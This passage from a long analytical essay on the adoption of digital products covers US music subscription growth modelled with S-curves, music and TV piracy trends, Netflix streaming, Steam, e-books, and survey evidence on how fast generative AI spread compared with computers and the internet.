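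Because of the three-month trial, Apple Music's first customers did not start paying until the end of September 2015, so they counted toward the annual average for only a quarter of that year. If 8 million Americans had begun paying then, they would have added 2 million to the average for 2015 and 8 million to the average for 2016, even if nobody else had joined. The RIAA does not publish figures for each service, so Apple's actual contribution is unknown.

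Apple already had its iTunes customers' payment details, so unlike Rhapsody, it did not have to ask them for a credit card number.

But one launch cannot explain the growth that followed. Subscriptions rose by 12.6 million in 2017, 11.6 million in 2018, 13.5 million in 2019 and 15.1 million in 2020, making 2016 the first of five consecutive years in which the United States added at least 11 million. Spotify was also growing quickly, and Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2017 RIAA Revenue Statistics* lists new competitors, including Amazon Music Unlimited and Pandora Premium.

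Discounts probably helped subscriptions grow. Subscription revenue averaged about $107 per subscription in 2015 and $100 in 2016, when a year of Spotify or Apple Music cost $120 at full price. Many subscribers must have been on student plans, trials or other offers. The average fell again, from $101 to $93, in 2020, the year with the largest increase in subscriptions.

Subscriptions have so far kept growing despite higher prices. Spotify raised its US price from $10.99 to $11.99 in July 2024 and to $12.99 in February 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026). Subscriptions rose by 6.5% in 2025, twice as fast as the year before.

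### An S-curve fitted with hindsight

The table looks like an S-curve, and the logistic equation that Griliches used for hybrid corn gives a rough measure of how steep it is. The calculation is easier with the equation rearranged as

ln(N / (K − N)) = b(t − t₀)

where N is now the number of subscriptions and K is the ceiling, also in subscriptions. If growth is logistic, the left-hand side rises in a straight line over time, and two points are enough to fix the line once K is known.

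If the ceiling is 110 million, slightly above the 2025 count, the left-hand side is ln(1.8/108.2) = −4.10 for 2011 and ln(22.6/87.4) = −1.35 for 2016. It rises by 2.74 in five years, so b is 0.55 a year. It reaches zero at the curve's midpoint, 2.5 years after the 2016 point. Each count is an average for its year and so belongs to the middle of that year, which means the midpoint falls at about the end of 2018. Growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln(81)/b, or 8.0 years.

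| Year | Curve (millions) | Actual (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| 2013 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 2015 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| 2017 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| 2019 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| 2021 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| 2023 | 101.6 | 96.8 |
| 2025 | 107.0 | 106.5 |

From 2017 to 2025, the curve stays within 5% of the actual figures, which is impressive for a line through two earlier points. However, its ceiling was set with hindsight. The actual climb from 10% to 90% of 110 million also took nearly nine years, slightly longer than the curve implies.

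The curve fits badly before 2011. It implies about 70,000 subscriptions in 2005, when there were 1.3 million, and it cannot reproduce the fall between 2007 and 2009. Subscriptions were on sale in the United States for more than thirteen years before their number reached 10% of the ceiling. A Bass curve with a very low coefficient of innovation, p = 0.003, takes about seven years to reach 10% and another eleven to reach 90%. Subscriptions took longer than the Bass curve to reach 10% and then grew faster, partly because phones and free tiers changed the product along the way.

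A ceiling of 110 million subscriptions has already proved too low. The RIAA's *Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue Report '26* (2026) puts the average for the first half of 2026 at 111.1 million. Yearly growth slowed from 15.1 million in 2020 to 3.2 million in 2024, then doubled to 6.5 million in 2025. A forecast made in 2024 could easily have put the ceiling not far above 100 million.

### The same curve fitted in 2015

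A forecaster in early 2016 would have had only the counts for 2011 to 2015. One can reproduce the calculation by choosing a ceiling K, calculating ln(N / (K − N)) for each year's count N, and fitting a straight line to the five values by least squares. The table shows the results for four ceilings, using the revised count of 6.2 million for 2013. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the curve and the five counts.

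| Assumed ceiling (millions) | Typical error, 2011–2015 (millions) | Forecast for 2016 (millions) | Forecast for 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 13.9 | 20 |
| 110 | 0.7 | 17.8 | 102 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 236 |
| Actual | – | 22.7 | 106.5 |

A ceiling of 20 million American subscriptions fits the first five years better than 110 million does, and 15 million fits slightly better still. A forecaster who chose the ceiling by fit would therefore have expected subscriptions to level off at less than a fifth of their eventual number. They would have predicted 14 million or fewer for 2016, when the actual count was almost 23 million.

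On a logistic curve, the number of users, N, grows at a proportional rate of b(1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. While N is a small part of K, growth is almost exponential and the ceiling has little effect on it. At 10.8 million subscriptions, growth should have slowed by 10% from its starting rate if the ceiling was 110 million, and by 4% if it was 300 million. To tell these ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to detect that difference of six percentage points. But actual growth was 89% in 2012, 82% in 2013, about 25% in 2014 and 40% in 2015, and swings that large hide the difference completely.

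Early in the curve, N is approximately K × e^(−bt₀) × e^(bt), where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and b is the growth rate. We can estimate b and the product K × e^(−bt₀) from early data, but not K and t₀ separately. With b at 0.46, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint a year and a half later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

The low ceilings fit well here mainly because growth was weak in 2014. A logistic curve can explain a slowdown only as the approach of the ceiling, so one poor year makes the market look as if it is filling up. Growth was strong in 2016, and even the curve with a ceiling of 110 million was about 5 million too low that year, because the equation has no term for a new competitor with an app on every iPhone.

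An S-curve fitted five years earlier would have been even less accurate, levelling off below 2 million subscriptions. The number had stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 million since 2005, and Friedlander described subscriptions as "relatively flat for the five or six years we've been tracking them" in Hypebot's *Digital Radio Paid Musicians $36 Million More Than Paid Subcriptions Last Year*.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the number of smartphone owners or adoption in a country that is further ahead. In 2013 Swedes were playing about 21 times as many of Spotify's top songs per head as Americans were, which suggested that the American market had room to grow. But the French, who had had Spotify for five years, were playing only a third as many per head as Americans. To choose between Sweden and France as a guide, a forecaster would have had to judge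 why they differed, and American subscription counts could not have helped with that.

### Streaming outside the United States

The IFPI, the record industry's international association, counted 837 million users of paid subscription accounts in 2025, or about one in ten people in the world (*Global Music Report 2026*, 2026). That number can include everyone on a family plan, so it is not comparable with the RIAA's 106.5 million, which is a count of plans.

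Streaming, both paid and free, earned 69.6% of the world's recorded-music revenue in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026). Paid subscriptions alone earned 52.4%. Total revenue was $31.7 billion, well over double the low of $13.1 billion in 2014. Both totals are what labels, distributors and artists received, not adjusted for inflation.

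The world market is still adding users quickly, though no faster than before. It added 94 million in 2022, 77 million in 2023, 84 million in 2024 and 73 million in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026). Total music revenue grew by 17% in Latin America in 2025 and by 15% in both sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 3.5% in the United States and Canada.

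Streaming also has its highest share of music revenue in some of the regions where it is growing fastest. It earned 88% of revenue in Latin America and 97.5% in the Middle East and North Africa, both higher than in the United States. Asia accounted for 45% of the world's revenue from CDs, vinyl and other physical formats, and Japan was the largest market for them. Streaming evidently levels off at different shares of revenue in different countries, just as hybrid corn had different ceilings in Iowa and western Kansas.

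### Music piracy since 2017

Music piracy fell a long way over the same period, at least by the most widely used measure. The average internet user in the EU visited music piracy sites about 2.6 times a month in 2017 and 0.6 times a month in 2023, according to Complete Music Update's *Music piracy in Europe down 75% in seven years* (2024). The figures come from the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which uses data from MUSO, a company that monitors piracy websites and sells anti-piracy services.

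*Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, Djail and Wajsman, 2024) shows that piracy of music, films and television together fell by only about half over those years. Music piracy fell further, as one would expect if good legal services reduce piracy, because one subscription covers nearly all music, but no video subscription is as complete. The study also found more music piracy in countries with greater income inequality, a larger share of young people and more tolerant attitudes to piracy. These correlations between countries cannot show what caused the decline.

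Worldwide, visits to music piracy sites dropped sharply until 2020, partly recovered between 2021 and 2023, and began falling again in the middle of 2023, according to MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026). The EU figure was also slightly higher in 2023 than in 2022, although a known data error produced a false spike in July 2023. Paid streaming gained 94 million users worldwide in 2022, during the rebound, so more subscribers do not always mean fewer visits to piracy sites.

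In 2025 visits to music piracy sites fell by 40%, from 13.98 billion to 8.35 billion, or about two and a half visits a year for each internet user covered by the data. MUSO credits licensed streaming for the long decline, but new subscribers can hardly explain such a large fall in one year. The number of paid streaming users grew by just under 10% that year. At the rate Wlömert and Papies estimated for BitTorrent in 2012–2014, that growth would reduce piracy by about 1%. The rate may not apply to today's sites, but it would have to be nearly forty times higher for new subscribers to explain the whole fall.

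A more likely cause is something that affected the sites directly, such as closures, blocking or lower search rankings. Visits to film and software piracy sites also fell by about a quarter or more in 2025, which suggests the cause was not specific to music. MUSO does not provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

The main form of remaining music piracy is stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of audio from a streaming site such as YouTube. The user pastes a video's address into a ripping site, which returns the soundtrack as an audio file. Unlike Napster, this doesn't require other users to share files. Ripping made up nearly half of visits to music piracy sites from the EU in 2023, compared with 26% for ordinary downloading and 21% for unlicensed streaming. MUSO counts ripping as downloading in its worldwide figures, where downloads of all kinds made up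 84% of visits in 2025.

Stream ripping depends on legal streaming because it copies recordings from licensed or ad-funded services. It gives people a file they can keep and play offline without advertisements, which free services usually do not. In the EU, people used phones and tablets for music piracy twice as often as they used computers. Many of these mobile users may use ripping sites to avoid paying for offline listening.

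### Visits, songs and people

MUSO's figures measure visits to piracy sites. A visit begins when someone opens a page and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Each visit counts once, whether the visitor saves one song, a thousand songs or none.

MUSO itself warns that a fall in visits need not mean a proportional fall in the amount of music people copy. Suppose that in one month, one person visits a ripping site thirty times and saves one song each time, while another visits a torrent site once and downloads a collection of 1,000 songs. If the first person stops the next month and the second downloads two such collections in separate visits, visits fall from 31 to 2, while songs copied rise from 1,030 to 2,000.

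Visit counts also don't measure how many people are involved. Researchers need surveys for that, and these have generally found a slower decline. The RIAA's *American Music's Digital Revolution* charts surveys of American internet users aged 13 and over by MusicWatch, a market research firm. The share using legal streaming rose from 38% in 2009 to 54% in 2013, while the share using file-sharing networks or cyberlockers fell only from 15% to 13%. Evidently, many of the people who took up streaming had not pirated music before or had not stopped.

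The number of Americans pirating music fell much less than the percentage of internet users who did, because more people were online. Pew's 29% of American internet users in the spring of 2003 amounted to about 35 million people. If about four-fifths of Americans aged 13 and over were online in 2013, MusicWatch's 13% was still some 27 million. The survey questions differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

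British surveys from the same decade showed that people can also cut back on piracy a great deal before they stop. The number of people who pirate music could have fallen by much less than the 40% fall in visits in 2025. The surveys are too old to show whether it did, and MusicWatch's piracy figure did not count stream-ripping, now the most common method.

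## 2003–2026: Film, television and games moved online at different speeds

Music alone cannot show why subscriptions took so long to catch on, because smartphones, free tiers and nearly complete catalogues reached most listeners within a few years of each other. Film, television, games and books went online with different combinations of these, so comparing them gives a rough test of which mattered.

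### Netflix and the spread of video subscriptions

On 16 January 2007 Netflix (2007) announced that its DVD-by-post customers could also watch about 1,000 films and series on their computers, compared with more than 70,000 titles available on DVD. Streaming cost nothing extra, but it worked only on a PC, needed a connection of at least one megabit per second, and was limited to six hours a month on the cheapest plan and 18 on the most popular one. Reed Hastings, the chief executive, expected mainstream use to take "a number of years" because of "content and technology hurdles".

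By 2015, 52% of American households had Netflix, Amazon Prime or Hulu, according to the Leichtman Research Group surveys in TV Technology's *About 83% of U.S. HH Have a SVOD Service from Netflix, Amazon*. That is a lag of eight calendar years. The share rose to 69% in 2018 and 83% in both 2022 and 2023. These figures probably slightly overstate the use of streaming video, since many households joined Amazon Prime for the free delivery.

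Video's eight years and music streaming's fifteen end at different thresholds, because the music figure measures how long streaming took to earn half of industry revenue. Paid music subscriptions did not reach half the number of American households until 2020, and some homes have more than one, so the share of households with a subscription passed half that year or later. On that measure, music took at least 19 years from Rhapsody's launch and at least nine from Spotify's American launch. Netflix's eight years are best compared with Spotify's nine, since each service eventually led its market. Counting from Movielink, a film download service that five studios opened in 2002, video took 13 years. Video was faster on both counts, but only slightly when each begins with the eventual leader.

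### What helped video and what held it back

Netflix already had customers when it introduced streaming. It reported 6.3 million subscribers at the end of 2006 (Netflix, 2007), and none of them had to enter a card number or decide whether streaming was worth paying for. In the last quarter of 2009, 48% of its subscribers streamed for more than 15 minutes, according to Netflix's *Form 10-K*. That was about 5.9 million accounts, when the entire US market for music subscriptions averaged 1.2 million. Fifteen minutes in three months is a very low threshold, so the figure shows how many subscribers used streaming but reveals little about how much they watched.

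Existing customers cannot explain Netflix's subscriber growth over the next two years. It added 2.9 million subscribers in 2009 and 7.7 million in 2010, which brought it to 20 million, according to Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2011). By then its service also worked on Blu-ray players, internet-connected televisions and the three main game consoles, which millions of families already had. Rhapsody's growth also resumed when it moved from computers to phones. Both services sold better once people could use them where they already watched or listened. But Netflix also extended many free trials from two weeks to a month, and in November 2010 it began selling streaming without DVDs for $7.99 a month. About 9% of its subscribers at the end of that year were on free trials.

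Home broadband also came at a better time for video than for music. About half of American adults had it in 2007, but few did when Rhapsody opened in 2001. Because people watch most films at home, video streaming could spread before smartphones and mobile data were common.

Exclusive catalogues could have sped up adoption, because a series that only one service carries is a reason to subscribe to it, or slowed adoption, because no single subscription replaces everything a household used to watch. They also give subscribers a reason to add another service, whereas music services mostly offer the same songs, so a second subscription adds little. According to Parks Associates' *Home Entertainment Forecast 2026*, 91% of households in the United States have at least one video service, and subscribing households had an average of 5.9 in 2025. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults,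 10% had never used a streaming service and 7% had stopped. With few households left to add, most further revenue growth will have to come from higher prices, advertising or extra subscriptions.

Netflix itself was bad at forecasting its growth and the shift to streaming. At the start of 2010 it expected to add 3.6 million subscribers that year, but it added more than twice as many. The company told shareholders that it expected an S-curve, but it could not predict from that how fast it would grow in the next year. Its annual report from early 2010 also predicted that DVDs would remain the main way most subscribers watched "for the foreseeable future". That autumn the company forecast that most subscribers would stream more than they watched on DVD in the final quarter of the year, a forecast that Forrester's *Netflix Is Now Primarily a Digital Video Company* (2010) highlighted from its results.

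### What happened when NBC left iTunes

A dispute between Apple and the television network NBC came close to an experiment in removing legal access, which nobody could have run on music listeners. Apple charged the same price for nearly every episode in the iTunes Store, and NBC wanted to vary its prices. The talks failed in August 2007, and by 1 December Apple had removed all of NBC's older programmes. NBC had reportedly supplied 40% of the store's video. ABC, CBS and Fox kept their programmes in the store, so they could serve as a comparison group.

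Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used difference-in-differences, as Adermon and Liang did for Sweden, with the other three networks as the comparison. Every day they recorded how often people downloaded each episode's file from Mininova, then the most popular site for finding BitTorrent files. They left out the current season, which Apple had never sold for NBC, and compared the two weeks before the removal with the two weeks after it. Their equation was

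ln(y(i,t)) = a(i) + c × D(t) + β × N(i) × D(t) + error

Here y(i,t) is the number of downloads of episode i on day t, and a(i) allows for some episodes always being more popular than others. D(t) is 1 after the removal and 0 before it, and N(i) is 1 for NBC's episodes and 0 for the rest. The coefficient c measures any change common to all four networks, and β the additional change for NBC.

Piracy increased by an estimated 11.4% or so (β = 0.114, 95% confidence interval 3.4% to 19.4%). Piracy of the two groups had moved together before 30 November, when Apple began taking programmes down, and the researchers found no similar rise for NBC in the same weeks of 2008. The increase was above 20% for comedy and science fiction and close to zero for drama. Whole seasons of old NBC programmes such as *Xena: Warrior Princess* also appeared on Mininova for the first time. The main estimate excludes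 these seasons, so it probably understates the effect.

The researchers estimate the increase at about 48,000 downloads a day, roughly twice the 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. They suggest that people new to BitTorrent have to learn how it works and get over any guilt, but that each extra episode is then nearly free, so former customers may download more than they used to buy. The estimate is too imprecise to confirm this. Its confidence interval runs from 13,500 to 77,400 downloads a day, so the increase may have been no larger than the number of lost sales.

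If learning to pirate takes a one-time effort, people who have already made that effort should be slow to go back to legal sources. NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, and piracy of its programmes fell by an estimated 7.7% relative to the other networks. Danaher and colleagues consider this consistent with a one-time effort because the fall was smaller than the earlier rise. But the new television season began at the same time and made the data very noisy. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 26% to a rise of about 11%, so we cannot tell whether the pirates went back to legal sources.

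The removal had no measurable effect on the Amazon sales rank of NBC's DVD box sets. People who had been buying episodes online apparently did not see the box sets as a substitute, at least in the first two weeks.

Later studies found that adding a legal source reduced piracy. MESA's *HITS Keynote Streaming Sharing Stealing* (2016) lists an 18% fall in piracy of programmes that ABC put on Hulu in 2009, and a 6.5% fall for older films that a studio put on iTunes in 2012. Hulu was free and ad-funded at the time, so the larger fall is consistent with free legal access drawing more people away from piracy than paid access does, as Spotify's early growth also suggested. However, the studies covered different content and years.

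### Why television piracy is ten times music piracy

Television piracy is still common. MUSO counted 83.4 billion visits to television piracy sites in 2025, compared with 16.8 billion for film and 8.4 billion for music. It attributes television piracy to catalogues split between competing services, regional restrictions and delayed releases. This would explain the gap with music, where one subscription covers nearly everything.

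Part of the gap comes from measuring piracy by visits. Streaming made up 97% of visits to television piracy sites, so viewers have to keep coming back. By contrast, most visits to music piracy sites are for downloads, which people can replay for years. The ratio of television to music visits is also unstable. It rose from about seven to one in 2024 to ten to one in 2025 because music visits fell much more than television visits, which fell by 14%.

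Some of the remaining television piracy has little to do with ordinary series on rival services.

| Type of television piracy, 2025 | Share of visits | Visits (billions) | Compared with all music piracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General film and series sites | 61% | 50.9 | 6.1 times |
| Anime | 25.7% | 21.4 | 2.6 times |
| Live sport | 11.6% | 9.7 | 1.2 times |
| Other live broadcasts | 1.7% | 1.4 | 0.2 times |

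Anime and live sport together account for about two-fifths of the gap between television and music. Anime fans outside Japan often have to wait for a licensed translation. The same MESA slides report that every ten days of delay between a film's domestic and foreign release cut DVD sales by 2 to 3%, which suggests that such waits matter. But people also pirate Japanese entertainment for other reasons. Japan ranked third in the world for piracy of publications, most of which is manga, even though Japanese readers do not need a translation.

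Live sport loses most of its value when the match ends, so viewers have little reason to wait for a cheaper version. In the EU, visits to sports piracy sites drop in June and July, when the main football leagues are on holiday. Bornas Cayuela and colleagues found more sports piracy in richer countries, and suggest that people there may already subscribe to music and video services and be reluctant to add another. Visits for live sport piracy fell slightly, from about 9.9 billion in 2024 to 9.7 billion, but their share of television piracy grew, and MUSO calls live sport the fastest-growing kind. These visit counts exclude pirate subscription services that people watch through a special box or app, which are popular for sport.

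That leaves about 51 billion visits to general sites, still six times the figure for music. Films help test whether split catalogues are responsible, because they are scattered across the same services as series. Yet visits to film piracy sites fell by 31% in 2025. MUSO credits faster digital releases and a shortage of new films after the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The first reason points more to delay than to split catalogues as the cause of piracy.

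Comparisons between countries also leave it unclear whether splitting programmes between services is the main cause of piracy. Bornas Cayuela and colleagues used seven years of data from all 27 EU countries and found less television piracy where there were more television channels. The number of online video platforms made no clear difference to television piracy, and film piracy was slightly lower where there were more of them. If splitting programmes were the main cause, one might expect more piracy where there were more platforms. However, an extra platform usually adds programmes as well as dividing up the existing ones, and the two effects could cancel out.

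The effect of price is harder to separate from that of split catalogues, because splitting is what makes a full catalogue expensive. Even at $10 each, six video services cost $60 a month, while Spotify costs $12.99. The European study did not include prices, but it did include income, which had no significant effect on television piracy, although richer countries had less film piracy. S&P Global (2026) found that the average price of American services' cheapest plans was flat from 2020 to 2023 and then rose sharply, for an average increase of 4.6% a year from 2020 to 2026. MUSO's figures imply that American visits to piracy sites of all kinds fell by about 29% in 2025, so any increase in piracy caused by higher prices was smaller than the decrease from other causes.

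Almost all music is also available legally for free, unlike video. A listener who won't pay can use Spotify's free tier or YouTube, but no free service carries most new series. This difference could explain much of the gap even if split catalogues had no effect.

People who pirate tend to have several of these reasons at once. *Business Model Responses to Digital Piracy* (Aversa, Hervas-Drane and Evenou, 2019) lists free access, a large catalogue and a way around release dates and regional limits among the attractions identified in earlier research. Splitting catalogues across services probably increases television piracy, but there is stronger evidence that people pirate programmes when no legal service has them or when they arrive late.

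### PC games and e-books

PC games moved online without an unlimited subscription. Valve, the American company behind *Half-Life*, released Steam in September 2003, at first mainly to update its own games. A year later it required Steam for *Half-Life 2*, even for people who had bought the game on disc. So when Valve began selling other companies' games in 2005, it already had an audience, as Netflix did. By the first half of 2010, about seven years after Steam's launch, Americans were buying more PC games as downloads than on disc, by NPD's count.

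Steam sells most games one at a time, and many have copy protection. PC players accepted this even though they could no longer lend or resell a game as they could a disc, which suggests that attachment to physical copies doesn't necessarily delay a digital product for long. Piracy can also continue alongside a successful legal shop. Sites offering compressed copies of PC games with the protection removed are still among the most visited software piracy sites.

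E-books had most of what early music subscriptions lacked. When Amazon launched the Kindle in November 2007, it sold both the reading device and the books, and buyers could download a book over the mobile network without a computer or a separate data plan. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who had read an e-book in the past year rose from 17% in 2011 to 23% in 2012 and 28% in 2014. Growth then almost stopped, and the share was 30% in 2021, when 65% had read a printed book.

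E-books probably had this low ceiling because a printed book was already portable, needed no battery and could be lent to a friend, so the digital version offered many readers only a small improvement. Hybrid corn had a low ceiling on the dry western edge of the Corn Belt for a similar reason. Piracy is an unlikely reason, because most people who avoided e-books kept reading print. Books also accounted for only about 2.3 billion visits to publishing piracy sites in 2025, or 3.5% of the total, while manga accounted for 73%.

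### The products compared

Each lag in the table below runs from the launch of the first or best-known service to a threshold for which there are figures. The thresholds differ, so a product with a shorter lag did not necessarily spread faster. When a product took off late, it was usually because people could not at first use it on a device they already had. How widely a product eventually spread depended more on how good the old product was, which is why e-books could spread quickly for a few years and still stop at under a third of adults.

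| Product | Launch | Threshold and calendar years to reach it | Free rival | Missing complement at launch | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music file sharing, US | Napster, 1999 | A tenth of the population, by 2003: about 4 | Radio | None for people already online | Unclear; lawsuits and legal services intervened |
| Music subscriptions, US | Rhapsody, 2001 | Half of industry revenue, 2016: 15. Subscriptions equal to half the number of households, 2020: 19 | File sharing, later YouTube | Major-label licences until 2002; smartphones | Not yet reached; 111 million subscriptions in early 2026 |
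| PC game downloads, US | Steam, 2003 | Half of PC games sold, 2010: 7 | Copies with the protection removed | Fast broadband; other companies' games | Nearly all PC games, though console games still sell on disc |
| Video subscriptions, US | Netflix streaming, 2007 | Half of households, 2015: 8 | BitTorrent and pirate streaming sites | A way to watch on a television; a larger catalogue | About 83 to 91% of households |
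| E-books, US | Kindle, 2007 | A fifth of adults reading one in a year, 2012: 5 | Library loans and pirated files | Few; the Kindle supplied the device and the connection | About 30% of adults so far |

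## 2022–2026: How fast generative AI has spread

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It was free and ran in a web browser, so most people who wanted to try it already had everything they needed. In that respect it was more like Napster than early music subscriptions such as Rhapsody. About two and a half years later, half of working-age Americans were using generative AI, although they still use it for only a small part of their work.

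### Launch dates and levels of use

OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could already write fluent text, in June 2020, but at first only to approved developers. As a starting date, GPT-3's release corresponds to Rhapsody's launch, and ChatGPT's to Spotify's. A third possible starting date is the arrival of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. The public had little access to agents before about 2025.

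Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) describe a repeated survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. In their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share using generative AI for any purpose passed half in the second quarter of 2025. Daily use is much less common, at 24% of all adults in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026).

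| Launch | Half of adults aged 18–64 use it at all (spring 2025) | About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily (February 2026) | Half of workers use it for work (not by August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | about 5 years | about 5½ years | more than 6 years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | about 2½ years | about 3¼ years | more than 3½ years |

Video subscriptions took eight years to reach half of American households, and music subscriptions took at least nine, even counting from Spotify's American launch. Those figures cover only paying households, whereas the AI surveys also count people who use free chatbots. Napster and Spotify's free tier are closer comparisons, and they also spread quickly.

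### The claim of 100 million users in two months

The best-known statistic about ChatGPT's growth, that it reached 100 million users in two months, is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS. They used Similarweb's estimates of website traffic to put ChatGPT's monthly users at 100 million in January 2023, and Reuters reported their note in early February. OpenAI had not published a figure.

Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million visitors a day. That is roughly 400 million daily visits over the month, so if 100 million people used it, each came on about four days on average. If they came more often than that, there were fewer than 100 million users. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so ChatGPT had certainly passed 100 million monthly users within a year. By December 2024, the company reported more than 300 million weekly users.

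Worldwide totals also favour recent products because far more people are online now than in 2000, so shares of a population are a fairer comparison. About 8.5% of Americans online at home used Napster in August 2000, 14 months after its release. In 2023, 18% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT probably spread faster, but these figures exaggerate its lead because Pew counted anyone who had used it even once, while the Napster figure covers a single month.

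### Computers and the internet at the same age

Bick and colleagues designed their survey so that they could compare generative AI with older technologies. In October 1984 the US government began using its monthly labour survey to ask workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later the economists asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They first defined the term and gave examples, and they asked separately about use outside work.

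Their survey runs online, with about 5,000 people in each of the two 2024 waves that supplied the main results. Participants come from a commercial panel of some 15 million members, which is not a random sample of Americans, so the researchers set targets for age, education, income and other traits, and weighted the answers to match government statistics. People who join online panels may still be unusually comfortable with technology. To check, the researchers compared their results with a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in the researchers' own survey later that year, so the panel does not seem badly skewed.

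They dated the personal computer from the IBM PC of August 1981, the internet from April 1995, when the US government opened it fully to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT. The table adds their later AI figures so readers can compare AI and the computer at the same age.

| Technology | After about two years | After about three years |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at work | – | 25% |
| Internet, any use | 20% | – |
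| Generative AI at work | 31% | 41% |
| Generative AI, any use | 46% | 56% |

The gap is widest outside work. In late 2024, by the researchers' first estimate, 34% of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. A home computer was expensive, and going online in the 1990s meant buying a modem and paying for a connection. Using a chatbot required neither purchase. Its faster spread therefore partly reflects how cheap it was to try, and does not show that people valued it more than a computer.

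The launch dates affect the result. Counting from 1977, when popular home computers such as the Apple II went on sale, would make the computer look slower. Counting from GPT-3 would remove most of AI's lead over the internet, which took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached two years after ChatGPT, or about four and a half years after GPT-3. ChatGPT is still the fairer starting point, because universities and researchers had used the internet long before 1995, much as developers had used GPT-3 before ChatGPT. The economists chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology first reached the mass market.

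The comparison may also overstate how fast computers spread at work. The 1984 question covered any computer, so the 25% could include office staff typing at terminals connected to mainframes older than the IBM PC. Women were more likely than men to use a computer at work that year, mainly because so many secretaries used one.

Bick and colleagues have strengthened their conclusion about generative AI at work over time. Early versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put use at work in 2024 at about 27% and said it had spread as fast as the computer. The researchers later raised their estimate of overall use in late 2024 from 39% to 45%, but their October 2025 revision still said "as fast as". The version published in 2026 says "faster than". Its abstract gives the same figures for late 2024 as the October revision.

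*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, goes further and describes AI's speed of adoption as "unprecedented", citing the early version of the economists' paper. That version supported the claim for overall use, compared with computers and the internet, but not for use at work.

### Education gaps at similar levels of use

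Comparing technologies by how long they have been available mixes up how fast they spread with how unequally they spread. In 2024 about 40% of American workers with a degree used generative AI at work, compared with about 20% of those without one. The gap for computers was similar in 1984. But a 20-point gap is larger relative to overall use when a quarter of people use a product than when nearly everyone does.

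In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) compared the two technologies at similar levels of use. For each European country, he looked for the year when internet use had been closest to the 2025 rate of generative AI use among people aged 16 to 74. Sixteen of 35 countries had a match within five percentage points. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025 and 36.6% used the internet in 2003.

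| Spain | Everyone | High education | Low education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 2003 | 36.6% | 71.2% | 14.9% | 56.3 points |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 37.9% | 50.6% | 20.2% | 30.4 points |

The median gap across the 16 countries was 56.4 points for the internet and 28.6 for AI. The gap was smaller for AI in every country except North Macedonia, where the two were almost equal.

Part of the difference is arithmetic, because Europeans have become more educated. For example, if graduates are a quarter of the population and 60% of them use a product, compared with 20% of everyone else, overall use is 30% and the gap is 40 points. If graduates are half the population, rates of 45% and 15% also give overall use of 30%. Graduates are still three times as likely to use the product, but the gap is only 30 points.

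When Watanabe used two ways of matching that take education levels into account, the median difference between AI and the internet fell to about 10 to 12 points, though these covered only seven and eight countries. He also compared ratios instead of gaps. Highly educated people were typically 2.8 times as likely as those with little education to use AI, and 3.9 times as likely to use the internet. This result is fragile. After he removed the five countries matched to their first year of internet data, the ratio was still smaller for AI in nine of the remaining 11, but chance could more easily explain that.

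Teenagers also complicate the comparison, because the statistics classify people still at school by the education they have completed so far. In Czechia, people with little education used generative AI more than the population as a whole. But among people aged 25 to 54, a group that excludes most students, the education gap in percentage points was also smaller for AI in all 12 countries that could be matched.

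The evidence therefore supports the view that the gap is smaller for AI, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest. It doesn't cover countries where the internet spread early, such as Germany and Sweden, because their data begin too late for a match. It also doesn't show how well or how often people use AI. One would expect a smaller gap for a free product that runs on devices people already own, but Watanabe did not test that explanation.

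### Is use at work still rising?

Bick and colleagues have repeated their survey every quarter. The figures for work come from their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the figures for August 2026 come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the same survey.

| Survey | Any use, adults aged 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults |
|---|---|---|
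| 2024, third quarter | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| 2024, fourth quarter | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| 2025, first quarter | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| 2025, second quarter | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| 2025, third quarter | 54.5% | 37.4% |
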